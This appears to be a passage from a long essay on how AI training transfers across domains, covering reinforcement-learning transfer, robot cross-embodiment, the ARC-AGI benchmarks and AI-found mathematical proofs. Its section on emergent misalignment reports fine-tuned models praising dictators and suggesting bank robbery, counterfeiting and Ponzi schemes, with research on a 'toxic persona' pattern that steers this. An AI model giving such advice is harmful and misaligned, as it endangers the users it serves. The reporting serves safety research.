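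| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics did little for logic, and only training on puzzles improved puzzle performance much. The researchers suspect that pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics but few puzzles of these kinds. If so, fine-tuning in any domain can bring out mathematical ability that the model already has, but to improve in a domain that pretraining barely covered, the model needs examples from that domain. ARC Prize makes the related claim that models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of a domain.

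Some of the gains may not reflect greater ability. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and only 19.6% afterward. It probably improved by learning to finish with an answer in the required form.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from the same model, which scored 43.4% on a subset of GPQA both before any fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. On one mathematics test, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Formatting errors had been rare before training, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement in mathematics.

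Yin and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also helps on tasks with no answer key. They trained one copy of the model on 5,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers and another on 5,000 conversational requests, where a second model scored the responses according to what people tend to prefer. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a system's conversational answers with those of a reference system. The original model won 4.3% of these comparisons, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9%, and the copy trained on conversation won 61.2%.

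Training on mathematics improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. A wider range of checkable questions made little difference. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, won 30.3%. The model trained on conversation scored 79.2% on the MATH500 mathematics test, against 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming appeared after 1,000 training prompts, far too few to teach either subject from scratch.

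Experiments that train only on mathematics may also underestimate how much training can transfer to other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, compared six domains and found that training on problems about tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0 points. Training on a mixture of all six domains produced better results on every test than training on any single domain.

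### Negative transfer

An LLM uses the same weights for every domain, so a change to them that helps in one can undo what the model learned in another. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A model that learned mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%, so the damage came from the order of training and not from a basic conflict between the subjects.

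The order mattered even more with three domains. After training on science, then mathematics, then logic, the model scored 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic. Training in the opposite order gave 36.7% in science and 87.3% in logic. Mixing the three from the start gave 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, both higher than training on that subject alone. Mathematics fell slightly, from 82.8% to 80.4%.

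Training on a single subject can also lower scores in others, though by less. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone, which raised its average mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered its scores for conversation and following instructions by about one point each. Training on conversation alone lowered the mathematics score to 51.6, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that it improved mathematics. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues used the base version of the model, which had been through less training and so had more unused ability to bring out.

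AlphaZero's separate networks can't interfere with each other in this way, which is one reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code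 did not cause it, and that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised in programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it doesn't require training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and each resulting model was misaligned outside that field too. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

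The likely explanation is that the model already contains something like a character who gives bad advice. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf looked for such a pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal activity on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with its activity on prompts that described the speaker as careful. Blocking this pattern during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%.

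Nadaf tested only one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The contrast between insecure and educational code also didn't reappear. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

The size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 17% and 35% across several models and topics. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models became clearly misaligned after training on harmful data mixed with ordinary conversations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular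 questions would be afterwards.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the idea that what a model learns in one domain stays there. A developer who fine-tuned a model on car advice and tested it only on car advice would miss most of the change. But the model carries over a way of behaving rather than a new skill, and that behavior seems to come from pretraining, which included a lot of text by and about unpleasant people.

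### Skills passed between robots

Robots allow a more controlled test of transfer, because researchers usually know which robots and tasks their movement data cover. Robot models typically take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot and reported that a model trained on the mixture benefited from data collected on other robots.

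Later models have performed tasks on one robot after training on data for those tasks from another. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested three robots, one a humanoid, on tasks for which the developers had collected data only on another robot. Training on data from all three worked much better than training on one robot's data. A method for aligning the robots' movements improved results further, but less on the humanoid, whose body differs most from the others.

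Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, had a model fold T-shirts with a large two-armed robot, although all their folding data came from other robots. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with this robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The model did more than replay recorded movements, because it gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators recording data on a smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. Still, its training data included both shirt folding and other tasks on this robot, so only the combination was new. Yadlowsky and colleagues' small model had failed at a much simpler combination, adding a line to a wave.

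Robots can also learn from recordings of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had robot data on putting eggs into cartons but none on sorting them by colour. When they added recordings of people sorting eggs, with cameras tracking their hands, the robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Its success rate at tidying a spice rack in a kitchen that appeared only in the human recordings rose from 32% to 71%.

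Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training differed in variety. Human recordings did not help models with little or no such training, and may have made some of them worse at tidying a dresser. The recordings substantially helped only models that had trained on many combinations of scene and task. The small models studied by Raventós and colleagues and by Goddard and colleagues also needed enough variety in training before they could handle new tasks.

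Adding training data from other bodies, whether robot or human, can make a robot perform worse. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that when much of the data showed poor performance, joint training helped four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, but made two-legged ones much worse. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that methods that added human demonstrations indiscriminately could do worse than training on robot data alone. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, often with little advantage over using only the target robot's data. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that when performance does improve, the model may have learned useful movements from other robots, or may only have become less sensitive to how a scene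 looks.

### Absent from all training

The experiments on language models show transfer to domains absent from fine-tuning. They don't test transfer to domains absent from all training, because pretraining almost certainly included programming, science and conversation. A clean test would require removing a whole domain from the pretraining text, training a model on the rest, and checking whether it then learned the missing domain faster than an untrained model. The puzzles and logic problems used by Yang, Wang and colleagues probably come closest to a missing domain, since pretraining may have covered them only thinly, and they showed the least transfer.

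Robot experiments come closer to testing a model in a new domain. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained a model to describe robot movements in ordinary words, such as "move left 5 cm", while a smaller component produced the movements. They tested it on three robots that were not in its robot training data, with two tasks per robot and 20 attempts at each. It succeeded more than half the time on average, about twice as often as the best comparison model. The existing open models they tried all scored zero. Zha and colleagues think the words helped by connecting the movements to what the model had already learned from text and images.

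This shows that a fitted model can control a robot for which it had no movement data, but it isn't evidence of transfer to an entirely new domain. All three robots were single arms doing familiar kinds of work, such as picking up objects and pouring, and the model's earlier training on images may have included pictures of similar arms.

In some systems, people do part of the work of adapting to a new robot. The model in *PointPilot* (2026) predicts how an object should move, and separate software converts that into commands for a particular robot. In simulation, it grabbed a roller in 98% of attempts on a robot from its training, and in 85% and 79% on two others. A rival model fell from 100% to 79% and 21%. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, argue that success rates like these hide the work of connecting a model to a new body, such as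 calibrating its controls and making its grip reliable. They classified 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work left to do on a new robot. In most cases, a developer still had to match the model's outputs to the robot's controls or get it to handle physical contact reliably.

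## Puzzles built to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

It is hard to remove a whole domain from an LLM's training text, so Chollet instead designed puzzles that should not resemble anything in that text. His ARC-AGI test now has three versions, all run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In his 2019 paper, Chollet compares systems by what they needed in order to reach a given level of skill. Without some weights and averages, his formula for a single task is

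efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest program for the test that isn't contained in the shortest program for the practice material. If practice covers everything in the test, the difficulty is zero, and a good result is no evidence of intelligence. Priors are what a system knows about a task before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. For a given level of skill, efficiency is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. If two systems become equally good at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and that sum is 0.3 for one and 3 for the other, their efficiencies are 2 and 0.2. Chollet's measure of intelligence averages such figures over a range of tasks.

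These quantities are based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, so in practice the formula is a guide to designing tests. A designer can choose tasks that differ from the practice material, supply very few examples, and try to give everyone the same priors.

Priors are hard to equalise when testing LLMs, because everything they learned in training counts as a prior. ARC Prize restricts its puzzles to "core knowledge", which people have at birth or pick up very early with little teaching, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols, since these would favour whoever had learned them. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, said in a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair that a well-known game would be unsuitable. Models had been playing Pokémon, he said,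 but their training data already contained material about it, so nobody could tell what they had learned by playing.

### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

In one of the public practice puzzles, every input is a 3-by-3 grid with some coloured cells and some black ones, and every output is a 9-by-9 grid. The output is divided into nine 3-by-3 blocks, one for each input cell, in the same arrangement. A block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured, and all black if its cell is black. If only the four corners of the input are coloured, the output has a copy of the input in each corner and 16 coloured cells in total. Most people can see the rule after two or three examples, though few could have seen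 it before.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by memorising answers to other puzzles. ARC Prize also keeps the puzzles used for official scoring private. According to the technical report for the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules.

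### Larger models, then search

For four years, the first test was good evidence for premise 2. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet says that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up base LLMs (models without test-time adaptation) more than 10,000-fold over roughly that period. A much cruder program, which tried out combinations of hand-written operations, won a 2020 competition with a score of about 20%.

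Scores rose once systems began to adapt during the test. In the 2024 competition, a system that kept training on the examples in each puzzle reached 53.5%, and *ARC-AGI-2* notes that all the top teams used some form of test-time adaptation. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize used 100 private puzzles to check for overfitting, meaning reliance on details of the practice material, according to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so o3 had seen the format before, but it still had to work out the rule for each private puzzle.

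These scores are easy to misjudge without knowing how well people do. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the practice puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 64% on a harder public set. For 99% of the puzzles in the harder set, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it. The claim that humans can solve the test therefore means that someone can solve nearly every puzzle, even though the average person doesn't score 100%.

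AI systems passed the 85% required for the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize less than two years after the test came out in March 2025. At its release, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for base LLMs and single-digit scores for reasoning systems. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised its answers, at $30 per puzzle. Competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, reached 24.03% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that three other teams also passed 85%.

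### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

In the game FT09, the player sees a board of coloured tiles, some with small patterns on them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that each patterned tile specifies which of its neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this hidden rule by acting and watching what changes.

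Every game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. A player can win a level with a mistaken theory of the game, so each new level tests whether the player can distinguish the game's rules from what merely happened to be true in the previous level. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that treated the objects in the game WA30 as "pushable boxes". It passed the first level on that theory and failed the second because it kept relying on it.

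An in-house studio builds the games under rules intended to keep them new. Designers must avoid resemblances to existing video games and to each other's work. To check this, they look for a single program that solves two games and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 100 lines each and a joint one takes 90, the games are probably too similar.

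ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps two more sets of 55 games each, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models and a "fully private" set for the competition. Both are harder than the public set and deliberately different from it.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games, ten to each game, and kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score on a level is

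(human actions ÷ model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it needs 20 actions, it scores 25%. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model in the official tests once it has taken five times as many actions as the human took. The model in the first example would be cut off at 50 actions and score 0% instead of 1%, a difference that hardly matters.

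Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. The score therefore measures efficient learning and can't be converted into a share of games solved.

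People don't score 100% on this index either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Even with such strict scoring, a model that completed only the first level of every game at human efficiency would get about 4.8% if the games had six levels and 1.8% if they had ten. The first level is a tutorial, so the models were mostly failing the tutorials or wasting many moves on them.

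In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 recorded games to examine how two newer models went wrong. Both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's report on the analysis, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% soon afterwards.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. In a run with the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than even those models that could finish the games. Brute-force systems waste actions, but frontier models that understand how a game works generally play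 it about as efficiently as people.

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. The table combines the scores that Faisal reports from that announcement with the September scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

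In the offline competition, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

Semafor reported in spring 2026 that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 as real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize now calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that it said at launch that such results wouldn't show this. Unlike most real-world situations, the games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

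### Does the model adapt, or the harness?

Astra's two September scores differ by 37 percentage points, so the harness matters a great deal. At first, ARC Prize gave models only a short instruction to win the game and their own previous replies as memory, with no tools, because people can build a good deal of intelligence into a harness. In one variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model use code to search its history. In the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the Duke harness. The Duke researchers had built their harness after seeing only a few of the public games.

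OpenAI objected that the minimal harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though its models normally keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has become too long. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

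Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as saying settings are fair if a company developed them for general use and offers them to all its customers. He saw a "potential parity issue" in giving each company's model different settings, but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes scores under both conditions.

OpenAI has the better of this argument. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and both would help with any long task. A person would also play worse if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes to go by. Comparing companies' models with each other is a separate matter, and the shared harness is still useful for that. (The Decoder's own comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% is unreliable, because Sol's score came from the easier public games.)

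Other harnesses do supply a strategy. On the day of the launch, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had scored 36.08% on the public games for $1,005 using the company's software. Without it, the model had scored 0.25% for $8,900. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described Schema, a harness that makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

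An experiment in the accompanying paper, *Schema* (2026), separates learning the rules from using them. On one level, a version of the system without the planning step had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded changes in the game, but it needed 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system. The official formula would give it about a thirteenth of the credit on that level, even though it had learned the rules equally well.

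Roitblat could say that Schema's designers did the thinking, since they chose the scientific method for the model. But they did not give it the rules of any game, and its weights stayed fixed. Schema's near-perfect scores come only from the public games, and for games where the first run went badly, the team used the better of two runs. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, warns that such a score shows only that the public set has become too easy, because the model he used was released after the games were. ARC Prize made a similar point at launch by releasing a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

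The offline competition is a stricter test because its games are hidden. Frieder's system, which records rules and scripts in files as it plays, scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It runs an open LLM with 176 billion weights, heavily compressed so that the whole system fits on a single graphics card. It has nine hours to play all the games. After six hours, one of the submissions switched to weights that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

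Astra also learned by taking notes. It invented a compact notation for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for WA30, the game with the supposedly pushable boxes. Here "empty" means that the player wasn't carrying anything. In another harness, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added modules for combat and patrolling guards as it encountered them.

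The argument about harnesses therefore affects how high the scores are, but not whether systems with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with little more than the notes it chose to keep. Harness techniques can also become part of the model. ARC Prize notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into o1, and expects the best new harness ideas to be built into models too.

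A system can score highly and still have gaps in what it learned. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied the same open LLM that Frieder used, which, according to the paper's subtitle, "states the rules but skips the test". The paper points out that a system can complete a level while several explanations of the level remain possible.

### Training on lookalikes

A more serious objection is that the puzzles may no longer be new. Developers can't train on the private puzzles, but they can make millions of similar ones. A model generates a puzzle, solves it and checks the answer with a program, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. If the generated puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, a private puzzle will nearly always be close to one the model has trained on.

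ARC Prize believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

The clue is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC-AGI material, and the model evidently recognised the test from its format. But the practice puzzles and much discussion of them are public, so almost any training data taken from the web would include them. We can't tell from the clue whether Google trained the model on millions of similar puzzles, or how much lower its score would have been otherwise.

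Results from small systems are stronger evidence against the idea that a high score requires general ability. The winning entry of 2025 relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and used a model with only 4 billion weights. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. That is close to the score of Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model, a year earlier. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Chollet's point that a developer can give a chess program skill without intelligence now also applies to the grid puzzles he designed.

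In his formula, practice on lookalikes lowers the generalisation difficulty and adds to the priors, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. But outsiders don't know either figure for a commercial model, because they can't inspect its training data. Each private puzzle still has its own rule, which a solver has to infer from a few examples. It is debatable whether each new rule makes a new task, as with Garg and colleagues' linear functions.

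ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its private games differ by design from the public ones. ARC Prize also refuses to publish official scores for systems built specifically for the test. However, it can't inspect a company's training data, and a developer could generate thousands of small, instruction-free games as easily as grid puzzles. *Schema*, published in September, reports that models whose training data predates the games' release scored at most 30% with the official basic harness. The later jump in scores may reflect better models, practice on similar games or both.

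Commercial games are a useful cross-check. OpenAI's article mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The task was new, although the training data probably included a lot about the first *Slay the Spire*.

ARC-AGI-3 was probably close to a new domain for the models of March 2026, and they failed almost completely. Each semi-private game was a new task for Astra in September, but the domain may have become familiar by then. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn new tasks quickly, but weaker evidence about how it would do in new domains.

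### Is reasoning tied to knowledge?

ARC Prize argues in its April 2026 technical report that reasoning models succeed in domains that meet two conditions. The base model must know enough about the domain, and the domain must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Programming meets both, because the web is full of code and a computer can run tests on it. ARC Prize concludes that a model's reasoning ability is tied to its knowledge, whereas "human reasoning capability is *not* bound by domain knowledge". On this view, companies will automate one field after another by collecting data and building automatic checkers, and models will continue to perform poorly in fields where nobody has done so.

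The claim fits the weak transfer from mathematics to puzzles that Yang, Wang and colleagues found.

Astra's performance five months later is hard to reconcile with the claim. ARC Prize had designed the games so that domain knowledge would not help, and Astra learned them in fewer actions than most people needed. Astra may have acquired the relevant knowledge by training on similar games, since a game reports exactly when the player completes a level and so meets the condition about feedback. But if every success is taken as evidence that the training covered the domain, the claim is as hard to test as Howard's remark about the training distribution.

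A weaker and more plausible version is that models reason better where they know more and have had more practice with feedback. That would also be true of most people. To test the stronger version, ARC Prize would have to know what a model had trained on, or find a domain that is certainly absent from the training data.

### What the scores cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page plots scores against cost because the foundation considers efficiency part of intelligence. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize also calculated that enough electricity to match a brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

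However, money is a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because his formula counts knowledge and experience but leaves out computation. Astra can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points, just as the human testers could pause to think within their time limit. A high price is no reason to doubt that a system learned the game, although it is a reason to doubt that a company will use the system for cheap work.

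The price also depends heavily on the harness. Astra's best score with the standard harness cost $26,098, more than the better result did. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% for $38,166 with the standard harness and 98.0% for $21,298 with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a 99.0% score on the public games for $400, or $16 per game, which is about what the human testers earned. ARC Prize didn't verify that result, and the public games are easier.

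### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, possibly including itself.

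An invention is much harder to score than a game with a fixed goal because it has no answer key. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew the rules of every game and could find out in 20 minutes whether an ordinary person could learn them. Most people would fail a test that required an invention. If ARC-AGI-4 keeps the requirement that untrained members of the public can pass, its inventions will have to be small. If it drops that requirement, a model could fail and still be as general as most people.

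## What deployed systems have done on unsolved problems and paid work

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. They couldn't have copied the answers, because nobody had found them. Mathematicians have since worked out, at least partly, which ideas in the proofs were already in the literature and which were new.

### Multiplying matrices

The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that decades of refinement had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024,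 and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that methods can get as close to 9/4 as one likes, and in November a proof that none can do better.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) makes it easy to tell the old ideas in the October proof from the new ones. It applies one of the new ideas to a calculation that Strassen published in 1987. The calculation multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a single number, and also multiplies the list entry by entry with a second list and adds up the results. Done directly, this takes 2*n* multiplications. Nesting many copies of the calculation inside each other reduces the number of multiplications per level to *n* + 1, which for a list of three numbers is 4 instead of 6.

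Both parts of Strassen's calculation are small matrix multiplications, so a cheap way of doing them ought to limit ω. The trouble is that they share the first list, while the classical tool for drawing such conclusions, an inequality that Schönhage published in 1981, requires multiplications that share nothing. OpenAI's proof contains a "separation principle" that gets around this. Applied to Strassen's calculation, it gives

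*n* + 1 ≥ (2*n*)^(ω/3)

For *n* = 3, this means that 6^(ω/3) is at most 4, so ω is at most about 2.321. The old exponent of 2.371 would make 6^(ω/3) equal to 4.12, which is too large. One new inequality and a calculation from 1987 were enough to improve on every earlier result.

To get down to 9/4, the proof replaces Strassen's calculation with the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² multiplications if one pairs every coefficient with every other. It takes only 2*a* − 1 if one evaluates both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiplies the values at each point and reconstructs the answer from them. Mathematicians have long known this. The proof then uses rules for converting some polynomial multiplications into others. For example, one multiplication by a long polynomial can do the work of three shorter ones. Two of them use the long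 polynomial's lowest and highest coefficients, and there is room to squeeze in a third in a rearranged form. Together with the separation principle, these rules imply

*a*^(4/3) ≤ (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω)

This can hold for very large *a* only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, which means that ω is at most 9/4.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, rewrote the proof in terms of a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, and say the proof uses "new ideas". They also proved that combining its ingredients by the usual rules can't give anything below 9/4, though some other method might still have done better.

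The November proof ruled out an exponent of 2. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that at least a fixed multiple of *n*² multiplications, such as 2.5*n*², are needed, which left that exponent possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this half of the result shocked him more than the value of ω. He had never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

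Maier describes the argument as a long detour. It concerns networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Someone with a method whose exponent was below 9/4 could compress these networks repeatedly until they were smaller than another new theorem allows. The number 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns values to shared information, and these values behave like distances. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) identifies the decisive arrangement as a tripod with three arms of length 1. The distances between its tips add up to 6, a piece of information shared by all three tips has a value of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

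The theorem about checking lists was itself a discovery. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it implied a lower bound for Boolean circuits of a kind that researchers had sought since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians had to point this out after OpenAI published the paper. The model could evidently prove an important theorem that nobody had posed, though its paper didn't present the theorem as important.

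### The Riemann hypothesis

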